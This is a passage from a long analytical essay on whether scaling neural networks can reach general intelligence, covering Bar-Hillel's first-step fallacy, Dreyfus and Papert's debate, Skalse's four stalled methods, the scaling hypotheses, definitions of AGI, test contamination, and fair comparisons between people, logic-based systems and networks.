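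The choice of models also matters. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate ten times higher for matching abilities that some model already has. One commenter objected that this figure relied on models whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which makes the later savings look larger.

Progress also can't be divided neatly between computation and ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help little in small models and much more in large ones. A hypothetical technique might save 10% of the computation at small scale but be equivalent to four times the computation at large scale, so the gain depends on both the technique and the scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points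 out that some improvements also take a lot of computation to discover. Kaplan's statement therefore does not mean that the same progress would have happened on the computers of 2020.

Changes in the pace of progress also suggest that methods matter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of ability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up once, in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's once, in late 2025. This would make sense if each speedup came when the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

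Prediction error has also begun to fall faster, although this measure excludes the effects of reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Under a fixed scaling law, each tenfold increase in model size and data reduces loss by less than the last, so a sevenfold acceleration must come from much faster growth in computation, better methods or data, or a combination, and the loss curve alone does not show which.

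Some of these changes still count as scaling, which here can include new layouts of units but not a fundamentally new way of learning. Reinforcement learning is a borderline case because it keeps the same kind of network and gradient descent but trains the model on rewards for its own attempts instead of on examples of text.

The evidence that isolates the effect of size comes from models trained in much the same way, and it covers a narrower range. The largest Qwen3 model that Sinha and colleagues compared is eight times the size of the smallest, and the networks in which Redhardt and colleagues found that composition improved with scale were small and trained on artificial tasks. Over those ranges, premise 3 holds up fairly well. The much longer trend in commercial models also reflects methods that researchers invented during that time, so anyone who extends the trend assumes that researchers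 will keep inventing new ones.

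## When early success justifies extrapolation

Premise 4 of the argument from composition, that combination at an attainable scale is enough, is a forecast. People usually base it on how well networks have done so far. Early success has sometimes been excellent evidence that a method would reach its goal, but it has also sometimes misled most of a field.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation in 1951, and the experience led him to distrust early success. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he recalled that progress was fast at first. By 1952, researchers had found that replacing each Russian word with one or more English ones usually produced text that an expert in the subject could understand with effort. Ten years later, he thought the field had reached an impasse. According to one report, machine translations took about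 four times as long to read as human ones, and many of the remaining errors came from a lack of background knowledge. For example, a physicist who reads "slow neutrons and protons" usually knows whether the protons are slow too, but a program could not determine this from the grammar or a bigger dictionary.

Dreyfus (1992; first published in 1972), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes a later talk in which Bar-Hillel generalized the point. Bar-Hillel said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to assume that the rest is a matter of technical skill. He thought that going from nothing to doing a task a little is a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well. He called the mistake the fallacy of the successful first step.

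One of Dreyfus's examples is STUDENT, a program from the early 1960s that solved algebra problems written in English. It split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the pieces into equations, so it treated "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Its inventor, Daniel Bobrow, called it a first step toward communicating with computers in ordinary language. But the method worked only because the sentences in an algebra problem have to yield equations that can be solved, which is not true of ordinary conversation.

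Bar-Hillel warned that the remaining distance is longer than it looks, but Dreyfus thought this was too generous. He argued that nobody can call something a step toward a goal without a reason to think that more steps of the same kind would get there, and that the programs of the 1960s might even lead in the wrong direction. He and his brother Stuart later compared hopes for AI to the belief that someone climbing a tree is making progress toward the moon, a sentence that Speranza quotes in *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus and Herbert Paul Grice*. In 2012 Hubert Dreyfus made the comparison with a hill, saying that climbing one gives no assurance of reaching the sky.

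The opposite mistake is to treat an early failure as evidence that nothing will work. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of making it. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Papert pointed out that the failed experiments had taken less programming than a new programming language does. He expected an intelligent system to be large, so he thought the main obstacles were money and a shortage of skilled people. This was an early argument for scale, made in support of symbolic AI. Cyc, a symbolic AI project, later received about 2,000 person-years of work but did not achieve general intelligence.

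### Four methods and where they stopped

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse gives four examples of techniques that solved an easy version of a problem but could not solve the full one. Each is worth checking separately, because three stopped improving for different reasons and the fourth did not really stop.

A simple decision tree, which scores about 45% on CIFAR-10, classifies pictures by checking the brightness of one pixel at a time. Moving the object a little changes the pixel values, so the tree needs examples of each object in many positions. Neural networks scored about 65% on the same test in 2009 and more than 99% by 2020, after training on hundreds of millions of other pictures. Nobody in 2009 could have known from the scores of 45% and 65% which method had more room to improve. A better clue was that a network can reuse the same edge detector everywhere in a picture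 and build on its output, while a tree has to learn each position separately.

Skalse's second example is chess search applied to Go. A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches with a formula. Alpha-beta pruning lets the program abandon a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one it already has. With *b* legal moves per turn and a search *d* moves deep, this can reduce the number of positions from b^d to about b^(d/2). Chess has around 35 legal moves per turn and Go around 250, so a search 12 moves deep covers at least 1.8 billion positions in chess and 240 trillion in Go. At Deep Blue's speed, that would take nine seconds for chess and two weeks for Go.

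The formula for scoring positions was an even bigger problem. Counting the pieces roughly shows who is winning at chess, but the value of a Go stone depends on other stones all over the board, and nobody managed to write a good formula for Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using a different kind of search and neural networks trained to judge positions and suggest moves. The leading chess program, Stockfish, still uses alpha-beta pruning, but since 2020 it has scored positions with a neural network. Whether chess search "extended" to harder problems depends partly on whether a program with a learned formula counts as using the same method.

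Description logic is a family of languages for defining categories. If a parent is defined as a person with a child, and a grandparent as a person with a child who is a parent, a program can work out that every grandparent is a parent. Medical terminologies with hundreds of thousands of concepts rely on this. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every question in full first-order logic, so the designers of description logic deliberately restricted what it can express. The standard versions also cannot state that birds normally fly and then withdraw that conclusion for penguins. Anyone hoping to extend description logic to everyday reasoning could have learned of these limits in advance.

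Skalse's remaining example is that convolutional networks can recognize objects in photographs, but there was "seemingly" no way to use them to recognize events in videos. By 2017, João Carreira and Andrew Zisserman had already extended the networks' pattern detectors to cover time as well as space, and reached 98% accuracy on a standard test with short clips of 101 human actions. Following a long and complicated film is much harder, but the result showed that convolutional networks can recognize human actions in short videos.

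These cases show that early success can mislead, but not how often it does, because Skalse chose them as examples of methods that had stopped. Skalse also makes a stronger claim, that each level of performance often rules out most of the approaches that reached the level below. If so, how much a method's record tells us depends on how many levels it has passed. Suppose that one approach in 100 can go all the way, and that each of the others has an even chance of failing at every new level. An approach that has passed *k* levels then has this chance of being the one that can go all the way:

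1 / (1 + 99/2^k)

This is 2% after one level, 24% after five and 91% after ten. The starting figures are only illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. A long series of successes can be much stronger evidence than a single success. The levels have to be different kinds of obstacle, since ten similar exams are closer to one test than to ten. The same approach also has to pass all of them, because if researchers replaced half of the method along the way, the record is partly evidence about the researchers.

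### A ladder and a rocket

Skalse's comparison of logic-based AI to a moon ladder is useful because the ladder resembles a good plan in some ways. Reaching the moon requires height, and every added rung provides some. But an ordinary steel column of uniform thickness fails under its own weight at a height of about three kilometers, and the moon is 384,000 kilometers away. An engineer could calculate this limit before building anything.

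In 1945 no rocket had come anywhere near the moon either, yet it would have been reasonable to expect that one would. What matters for a rocket is speed, and escaping the Earth from its surface takes about 11.2 kilometers per second. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant equation in 1903:

speed gained = *u* ln(m₀/m₁)

Here *u* is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ its mass without. With an exhaust speed of three kilometers per second, and ignoring air resistance and gravity during the climb, a rocket needs to start about 42 times as heavy as it ends up. Engineers could manage this by dropping empty stages on the way. The German V-2 reached about 1.6 kilometers per second in the 1940s, the rocket that launched Sputnik reached almost eight in 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the moon in 1959.

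The contrast suggests five conditions for a sound extrapolation:

1. The quantity that is improving is part of the goal, or has a known connection to it.
2. A mechanism explains the improvement and implies that it will continue.
3. No known limit stands in the way.
4. The method has already reached points well on the way to the goal.
5. People who used the trend to make predictions in advance turned out to be right.

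The ladder meets the first condition but not the third or fourth. Even a method that meets all five may still fail because of an unknown limit.

### Logic in 1970 and networks now

| Condition | Logic in 1970 | Neural networks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal | Doubtful, since researchers chose problems that suited their programs | Partly, since models do a wide range of useful tasks |
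| Mechanism | Search, whose cost was known to explode | Theories explain falling error better than growing ability |
| No known limit | Failed | No proven barrier, but several practical ones |
| Intermediate points | Hardly any | Many, if the tasks really are on the way |
| Earlier predictions | Mostly wrong | Good for prediction error, mixed for abilities |

The symbolic programs of the 1960s could look impressive. Dreyfus describes one by Thomas Evans that solved the geometric analogies in intelligence tests about as well as an average tenth grader. But Marvin Minsky estimated that great intelligence would take a million facts, and the most general program in his 1968 collection, Ross Quillian's model of word meanings, contained only a few hundred, which defined 50 to 60 words. Minsky admitted that nobody knew how well Quillian's methods would work with more facts, and that the programs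 in the collection "will bog down inexorably as the information files grow". Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem, and neither happened in that time. So on the evidence available in 1970, there was already little reason to expect general intelligence from larger versions of these programs.

Networks do better on every condition, but not equally. They have met the fifth condition most clearly for prediction error. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth.

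On the first condition, researchers dispute what the tests measure. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) discuss reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. IQ is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others. The models' results lacked the correlations that would justify reading their scores the same way. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue more generally that tests for people and apes rely on an account of what an ability is for. Apes cooperate and compete, for example, so they benefit from working out what other apes know. Nobody has a comparable account for language models. This objection is weaker against tests that consist of work people want done, such as programming, since a working program is useful whatever ability produced it.

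One practical limit is the supply of text. Developers were already close to using all existing text when Skalse wrote, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning eases this limit by letting a model learn from its own attempts, but only where something can check the answers.

It is also hard to tell which achievements are steps toward general intelligence. Skalse lists two recurring mistakes. People misjudge which problems are harder, as early researchers did when they expected vision to be easier than planning. They also assume that one ability requires another. Many people thought a program would need abstract ideas such as "controlling the center" to play chess better than any human, but tree search was enough, so world-class chess was not the step toward general intelligence that they had supposed. This second mistake is less likely with a model that does many unrelated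 tasks than with a chess program, because it is unlikely that every one of those tasks can be done by a method that is useless for anything else.

The largest difference from the rocket is that nobody knows AI's equivalent of escape velocity, 11.2 kilometers per second. Developers can measure prediction error precisely and forecast it well, but there is no theory of how low that error must be, or how much computation is needed, for general intelligence. They can therefore be confident that the trend will continue without knowing how far it must go to reach the goal.

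The conditions can also rule out methods that later succeed, as they would have ruled out neural networks in 1970. At that time, people who disagreed about nearly everything else in AI all dismissed machines that learn and organize themselves. Bar-Hillel had called speculation about using them for translation premature at best. Dreyfus left them out of his book because, he said, they had produced no interesting results. Papert described those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organizing machines as extremists, closely related to Dreyfus's followers. All three had a point about the networks of their day. If a method fails the conditions, nobody yet has good grounds to extrapolate from it, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss it.

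### Which methods to compare with networks

A forecaster who doesn't know how networks work could look at how similar methods have fared. Sceptics usually group networks with earlier approaches to AI, all of which began well and fell short. Skalse presents this as a general reason for doubt, and adds that people have been especially prone to overrate programs that use language, beginning with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, instead argues that networks' own many limitations make them poor candidates for general intelligence.

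The record of earlier approaches is weaker evidence than it looks. Before anyone succeeds at something, every past attempt has failed, as was true of powered flight in 1902 and AI in 2000. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. Counting symbolic AI as one failure gives a chance of one in three, while counting 20 symbolic programs separately gives one in 22. The history does not settle which count to use, and the rule ignores everything that distinguishes the next attempt from the others.

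It is also unclear whether networks belong in the same group as logic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools that began at about the same time, one drawing on logic and the other on statistics and an idealized picture of the brain. By 1992, Hubert Dreyfus welcomed the return of networks as the end of the research program he had been attacking, though earlier editions of his book had overlooked networks.

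Defenders of scaling often cite a different grouping, from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin summarize it, 70 years of AI research show that methods built on human knowledge of a task help in the short term, but general methods of search and learning overtake them as computation gets cheaper. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton groups methods by whether they depend on built-in human knowledge, not by whether they use logic or networks. Cyc is among the losers because people wrote its knowledge by hand, while Deep Blue's search is among the winners even though it came from the symbolic tradition.

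The lesson gives only limited support to premise 4. It concerns which of two methods will do better on a task, and the better method could still fall short of general intelligence. Its examples are tasks with a clear score and either plenty of data or practice that is easy to generate. The winning methods also kept some human design, such as the convolutional layout of image networks. Sutton has since argued that language models are a poor example of the lesson because they begin by imitating human text instead of learning from their own experience. On that view, language models could be the next method to lose to a more general one.

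The defenders' strongest comparison is to the human brain, a network of fairly simple cells that already has general intelligence. Even Dreyfus, in a passage that Papert quotes, found it obvious that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behavior. Logic-based AI had no comparable example in 1970, unless one already believed that people think by applying rules to symbols. The brain proves that some network of cells can have general intelligence, but not that gradient descent will find such a network.

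Skalse objects that the brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent. Evolution shaped its structure over hundreds of millions of years, and researchers do not know how much of its wiring is innate or what rules govern its learning. Two systems made of similar parts can behave very differently if different processes connect those parts. Other animals' brains are also made of neurons, for example, but none of these animals does science. Neuron count alone does not explain the difference, since the long-finned pilot whale has roughly twice as many neocortical neurons as a person.

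A defender can reply that evolution cannot have specified the brain's wiring in detail. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits each, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. That is one bit for roughly every 16,000 connections, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. But six billion bits is ample room for good learning rules and a useful initial layout, which may be what current networks lack. Comparing one neuron to one artificial unit may also be misleading. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating one detailed model of a cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. The brain therefore makes it more likely that some kind of network will succeed, but it is much weaker evidence that current networks will succeed at the present rate of scaling.

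### How past forecasts turned out

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Automatic translation of scientific texts will never approach that of qualified people | Held for about 50 years, then failed |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do within 20 years | Failed by a wide margin |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Significant progress in games like chess must await a new kind of computer | Failed |
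| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | By 1982 Minsky was calling it one of the hardest problems in science |
| Constantin, 2017 | If general intelligence arrives within a century, it will take a conceptual breakthrough | Open |

The optimists were wrong about dates, while the sceptics wrongly extended a sound criticism of one method to all computers. Bar-Hillel, the clearest case, was right that machine translation had reached an impasse and that only "a radical change in the whole approach" could end it. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, still agreed with him more than 30 years later. The radical change was to learn from enormous collections of text, an approach from the family of ideas that Bar-Hillel had regarded as fantasy.

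In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play one written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. But he had also divided intelligent activity into four areas in the report, and argued that significant progress in two of them, including the one that covered chess, would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. Deep Blue was an ordinary digital computer, and so are the machines that run neural networks, although Dreyfus could fairly say that the networks themselves owe something to the brain.

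Skalse's list of things that GPT-3 could not do was not a forecast, but it is useful for checking how long such weaknesses last. GPT-3 could play decent chess, yet it could not find its way through a maze of about five locations described in words, or reverse a long word. A commenter on the essay reported that ChatGPT could not multiply 1,024 by 2,047. Current models can do all of this. Reversing a word was hard partly because models receive text as tokens rather than as separate letters. The maze and the multiplication need several dependent steps, which models now write out before they answer. None of these failures came from a permanent limit on networks, but larger size alone did not remove them.

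Catastrophic forgetting, another item on the list, has lasted longer. Training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knows, and a language model does not keep what it learns from a conversation in its weights. Skalse thought that solving the problem would probably take a new idea. Developers have mostly worked around it by letting models save notes and look things up, which leaves the weights unchanged. People can learn a new job over months without forgetting the old one, so this weakness is directly relevant to general intelligence.

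### Whether the new methods were breakthroughs

Constantin's forecast is harder to check because it depends on what counts as a conceptual breakthrough, though she gave examples of major and minor advances beforehand. She also thought AI was very unlikely to succeed without at least minor advances. She was soon right about the need for new designs, as the transformer appeared later in 2017.

By her standard the transformer is a minor advance, since it is a new layout of units trained by backpropagation. Training on human ratings and on checked answers is harder to classify. The basic methods of reinforcement learning are decades old, but applying them to large language models changed what the models could do. Skalse and a commenter disagreed about an early case, in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Skalse considered this a comparably minor addition to a big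 transformer. The commenter replied that, in that case, minor additions had produced huge gains in ability. Skalse agreed, but still wanted to know whether general intelligence would need new theoretical ideas.

"Breakthrough" can therefore refer to the novelty of an idea or to the size of its effect. If a large effect is enough, Constantin's forecast can hardly fail, because people will call whatever finally works a breakthrough. If novelty is required, the forecast is testable, and there is some evidence against it: since 2017, networks still trained with backpropagation have learned many of the concepts she doubted they could form. But her forecast was about general intelligence, so it could still prove correct if fixing some remaining weakness, such as forgetting, requires a new idea. Defenders of scaling can likewise protect their view by calling every successful change minor. Neither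 view can be tested unless its supporters say beforehand which changes would count against it.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find a similar problem in the scaling hypothesis, which they divide into a weak and a strong version. The weak version says that a model's error on text or images it has not seen falls as a power of the computation used to train it. Early studies found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task, so ten times the computation cuts the error by 15% to 55%. This version is easy to test, because it would be false if error stopped falling as computation grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also call it uninteresting, because nobody would care about the error if it had no connection with what models can do.

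In the strong version, the connection is that new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. Its supporters reason that a model cannot predict unfamiliar text by memorizing, so it must find a compact description of whatever produced the text, and that the best such description would be something like a simulation of the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described this as understanding the reality behind the next word. The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law shows that this reasoning can fail, at least for a small system with a narrow task.

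Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong version is unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Supporters can count any ability that appears as a success and explain any that does not by saying that the model was too small. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis had the same weakness.

This is a correctable fault in how people state the hypothesis. Scale could produce new abilities without those abilities being unpredictable. A supporter can name an ability, a test and an amount of computation in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and its programming problems. That forecast succeeded, but extrapolation did not work for every task. In one task, models were told the odds and outcome of a bet and had to judge whether it had been wise given the odds. Earlier models tended to judge the bet by its outcome, and larger ones did so more often than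 smaller ones. If that trend had continued, GPT-4 would have done worse still, but it answered almost every question correctly.

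## What a fair test requires

OpenAI's forecast of how well GPT-4 would solve programming problems was informative because the company chose the problems and the amount of computation before it knew the result. Forecasts of general intelligence are harder to test this way because people disagree about what general intelligence is. Even a good test can mislead if the model has already seen the answers or if a rival method did not have the same resources.

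### Choosing what to measure

Supporters of scaling can always find a test that the newest model passes, and critics can find one that it fails, so the two sides need to agree on what counts as general intelligence before testing. Their choice can decide the result, as two well-known definitions show.

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure, Chollet argues, because developers can "buy" it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. The formula is

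intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × Σ P(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill, and P(C) is the probability of that course. The other terms are:

- Value is how much people care about the task. It is zero for tasks that have nothing to do with human life.
- Skill is the score that counts as solving the task.
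- Difficulty, or "generalization difficulty" in full, is how far the solution goes beyond the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training, also from 0 to 1.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and has not yet absorbed.

Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. If it takes another 60 bits to produce that program from the simplest training solution and what the system knew at the start, the difficulty is 0.6. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the formula can't be calculated exactly, but it can guide the design of tests.

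Suppose two systems learn this task, each starting with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.4 and the other needs 5.8, because a slow learner may have to be shown the same information many times. With value and skill set to 1, the fast learner scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the slow one scores 0.6/6 = 0.1, although they end up equally skilled.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the abilities a system ends up with to those of a well-educated adult in ten areas, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people.

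A bright six-year-old would do well by Chollet's definition and badly by that of Hendrycks and colleagues, since the child learns quickly but knows little history and no calculus. A system that needed a million times as much training as a person could do badly by Chollet's definition and well by theirs, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not count how much training each ability took. Their test does include some learning, such as remembering a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories and 57% overall.

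Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia because it lacks lasting memory, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring parity in every area. It also notes that the tests and weights were chosen to judge AI, although the underlying theory was not devised for that purpose, so researchers should disclose those choices.

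Neither definition is generally accepted. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the research on human intelligence tests. It also describes a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many tasks it can do).

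According to the argument from composition, networks will be able to learn and carry out the tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. A test should therefore measure both how well a network performs tasks it has already learned and how efficiently it learns a new one, with a separate pass mark for each.

### New questions and unstated rules

For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains that the model was repeating the answer to a trick question, common on the internet, in which both weights are one kilo. If tested on the original question, the model would have appeared to understand weight.

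Contamination occurs when test questions or close copies of them get into the training data. Researchers can search the training data for the questions, but most developers do not publish their data, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or writing similar new ones. Suppose a model scores 70% on a published test and 50% on a new one. If the new test is equally hard, the model may have memorized 40% of the published answers and answered half of the rest correctly, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. To check that the tests are equally hard, researchers should give both to people who have seen neither.

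Developers correct failures as users report them, so a published question becomes less informative over time. Chollet therefore wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. A developer who knows the kind of puzzle in advance can build in a solution even if the exact puzzles are secret.

To test composition, researchers also have to withhold whole combinations from training, because new questions may contain only familiar ones. This was the case in the random SCAN test, which networks passed easily although they failed on new uses of "jump". Researchers must also check that the system can handle each part separately, since a failure might otherwise mean only that it never learned one of the parts. Invented words and operations make both steps much easier because the researchers control every example.

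Even with new material, it may be unclear which answer is right. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that "continue this sequence" questions always have more than one possible answer. Given 1, 2, 4, someone who doubles each number says 8, and someone who adds one, then two, then three says 7. A network that gives an unexpected answer may have generalized well from a different rule.

In an example from Chollet, two points on a line are labeled, −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which makes −0.1 false. Another rule is to copy the label of the nearest known point, which makes −0.1 true. The correct label in the example is "true", but the first two points don't determine that.

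Designers can get around this by building a network that can learn only the kind of rules they have in mind. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that such a network displays the designer's intelligence and will lack the common sense to adapt to other situations. They suspected that a network might share our sense of what is reasonable only if it had human needs, emotions and even a humanlike body.

That may be true of some social judgments, but many tests can avoid the problem more easily. Researchers can add examples until only one reasonable rule fits, as Ma and Anand did when they chose grids that ruled out one-step answers. They can also show the examples to people beforehand and drop any question on which people disagree. For practical tasks, they can often check the result directly, such as whether a program runs correctly. Researchers should not decide which rule they meant after seeing the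 answers.

### People and machines under the same conditions

A person can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is how it behaves on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys because they cannot control their hands well, though it can look as if they know nothing about gravity. When researchers show them an object that seems to float without support, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

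Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image network mistake a cat for a dog, although people notice nothing. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them were large enough to make the cat look somewhat like a dog to people too.
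- Give people the machine's limits. Networks label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe the patterns that way, but when they had to choose from a few of the network's labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People recognize an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only because researchers had chosen the pieces that were most useful to people. With pieces chosen for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

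Instructions and practice can matter just as much. In the sentence "The dogs that the boy who knows the teachers feeds are hungry", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", nine words earlier. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Millière and Rathkopf recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that Andrew Lampinen noticed the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

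The way researchers collect an answer can also hide an ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". They either asked the model which sentence was better or checked which one it gave a higher probability. Checking probabilities often gave better results, because the model did not also have to answer a question about grammar.

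Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases in how researchers judge models. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that every failure shows a missing competence, and mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a successful method because people do not use it. A fair test judges a method by how widely it works. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure can add, whereas one that looks up memorized sums cannot, because it will fail on sums outside its table. The narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models would therefore still count against those models.

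A related bias is to compare machines with an idealized person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from networks while excusing people's mistakes as lapses. Researchers should test real people on the same questions and say whether those people are average adults or experts. They should also give both sides the same time and tools, so a person gets a calculator if the model can run programs. Some differences will remain. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm does not get tired, and that a driver looking out for pedestrians cannot set aside their other knowledge.

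Practice is the hardest thing to equalize between people and models. By the age of 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while a large training set in 2023 had about 100,000 times as many tokens. Researchers can't sensibly give people trillions of words or test a model without its training, but they can teach both something invented and count the examples each one needs.

These allowances could excuse any failure, because a model's defender can always suggest that something other than a lack of competence caused it. Firestone's example of a chimpanzee shows where to stop. Chimpanzees cannot speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it much more likely that he lacked the competence. A defender of networks should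 likewise name the obstacle, remove it, and accept the result if the model still fails.

### Resources for logic and for networks

The comparison with logic is between a method that stalled and one that is still improving. If the stalled method had far fewer resources, its failure may be only weak evidence about its components. Cyc was the largest trial of hand-written rules, and the table compares it with large language models. The figures for Cyc's computation and word count are rough estimates.

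| Resource | Cyc | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | About 2,000 person-years in total | Over 25,000 people working full time on training data |
| Computation | At most about 10^21 operations | Up to about 10^26 operations to train one model |
| Data | 30 million assertions, or about 300 million words | Around 10 trillion tokens in 2023 |
| Years | About 40 | About 70 since the first perceptrons, or 14 since large image networks began to succeed |

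The estimate of Cyc's computation assumes a hundred processors doing ten billion operations a second for 40 years, which is generous for most of that period. Even so, training one large network can take about 100,000 times as much computation. The labor figure for language models comes from *Deep Learning with Python* and covers only the people, across all developers, who review failures and suggest better answers. Every year they put in more than 12 times the labor that went into Cyc over its whole history.

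Those people's work is also a small part of the human effort behind a language model. At 1,000 words an hour, writing 10 trillion tokens of text would take about four million person-years. Developers did not have to pay for most of this work, because people had already written the text for other reasons.

By 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, symbolic AI had undisputed control of the field's resources, graduate programs and journals, and research on networks had shrunk to "a few lonely, underfunded efforts". They thought it had been too early to give up on either approach. In 1988 they wrote that networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had.

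So logic has had a fair trial by the standards of its time, but never one with the data and computation that networks have now. Cyc might not have succeeded even with them, since it could not learn from ordinary text and already struggled to reason with the assertions it had. A fair comparison should count the inability to use more data as a weakness, but it is a weakness of hand-written rules and need not apply to logical components in general. A comparable trial would need a logical system that learns from data, and the largest of the trained gate circuits described earlier has only 61 million gates.

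Researchers also have to decide what "equal" means. Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computation, time and energy, although he mentions them as possible additions. Programs that search for short rules can learn from five examples but may need an enormous amount of computation, so they do well when both sides get the same data but badly when computing time is matched instead. Size is also hard to match, because a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers takes well over a thousand gates, so a network with a million weights is not the same size as a circuit with a million gates. It is safest to run the comparison at several budgets and report each resource separately.

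### Taking the system apart

Many successful AI systems combine a neural network with other components, so people may credit the network with work that another component did. Researchers can find out what each component contributes by removing one at a time and repeating the test.

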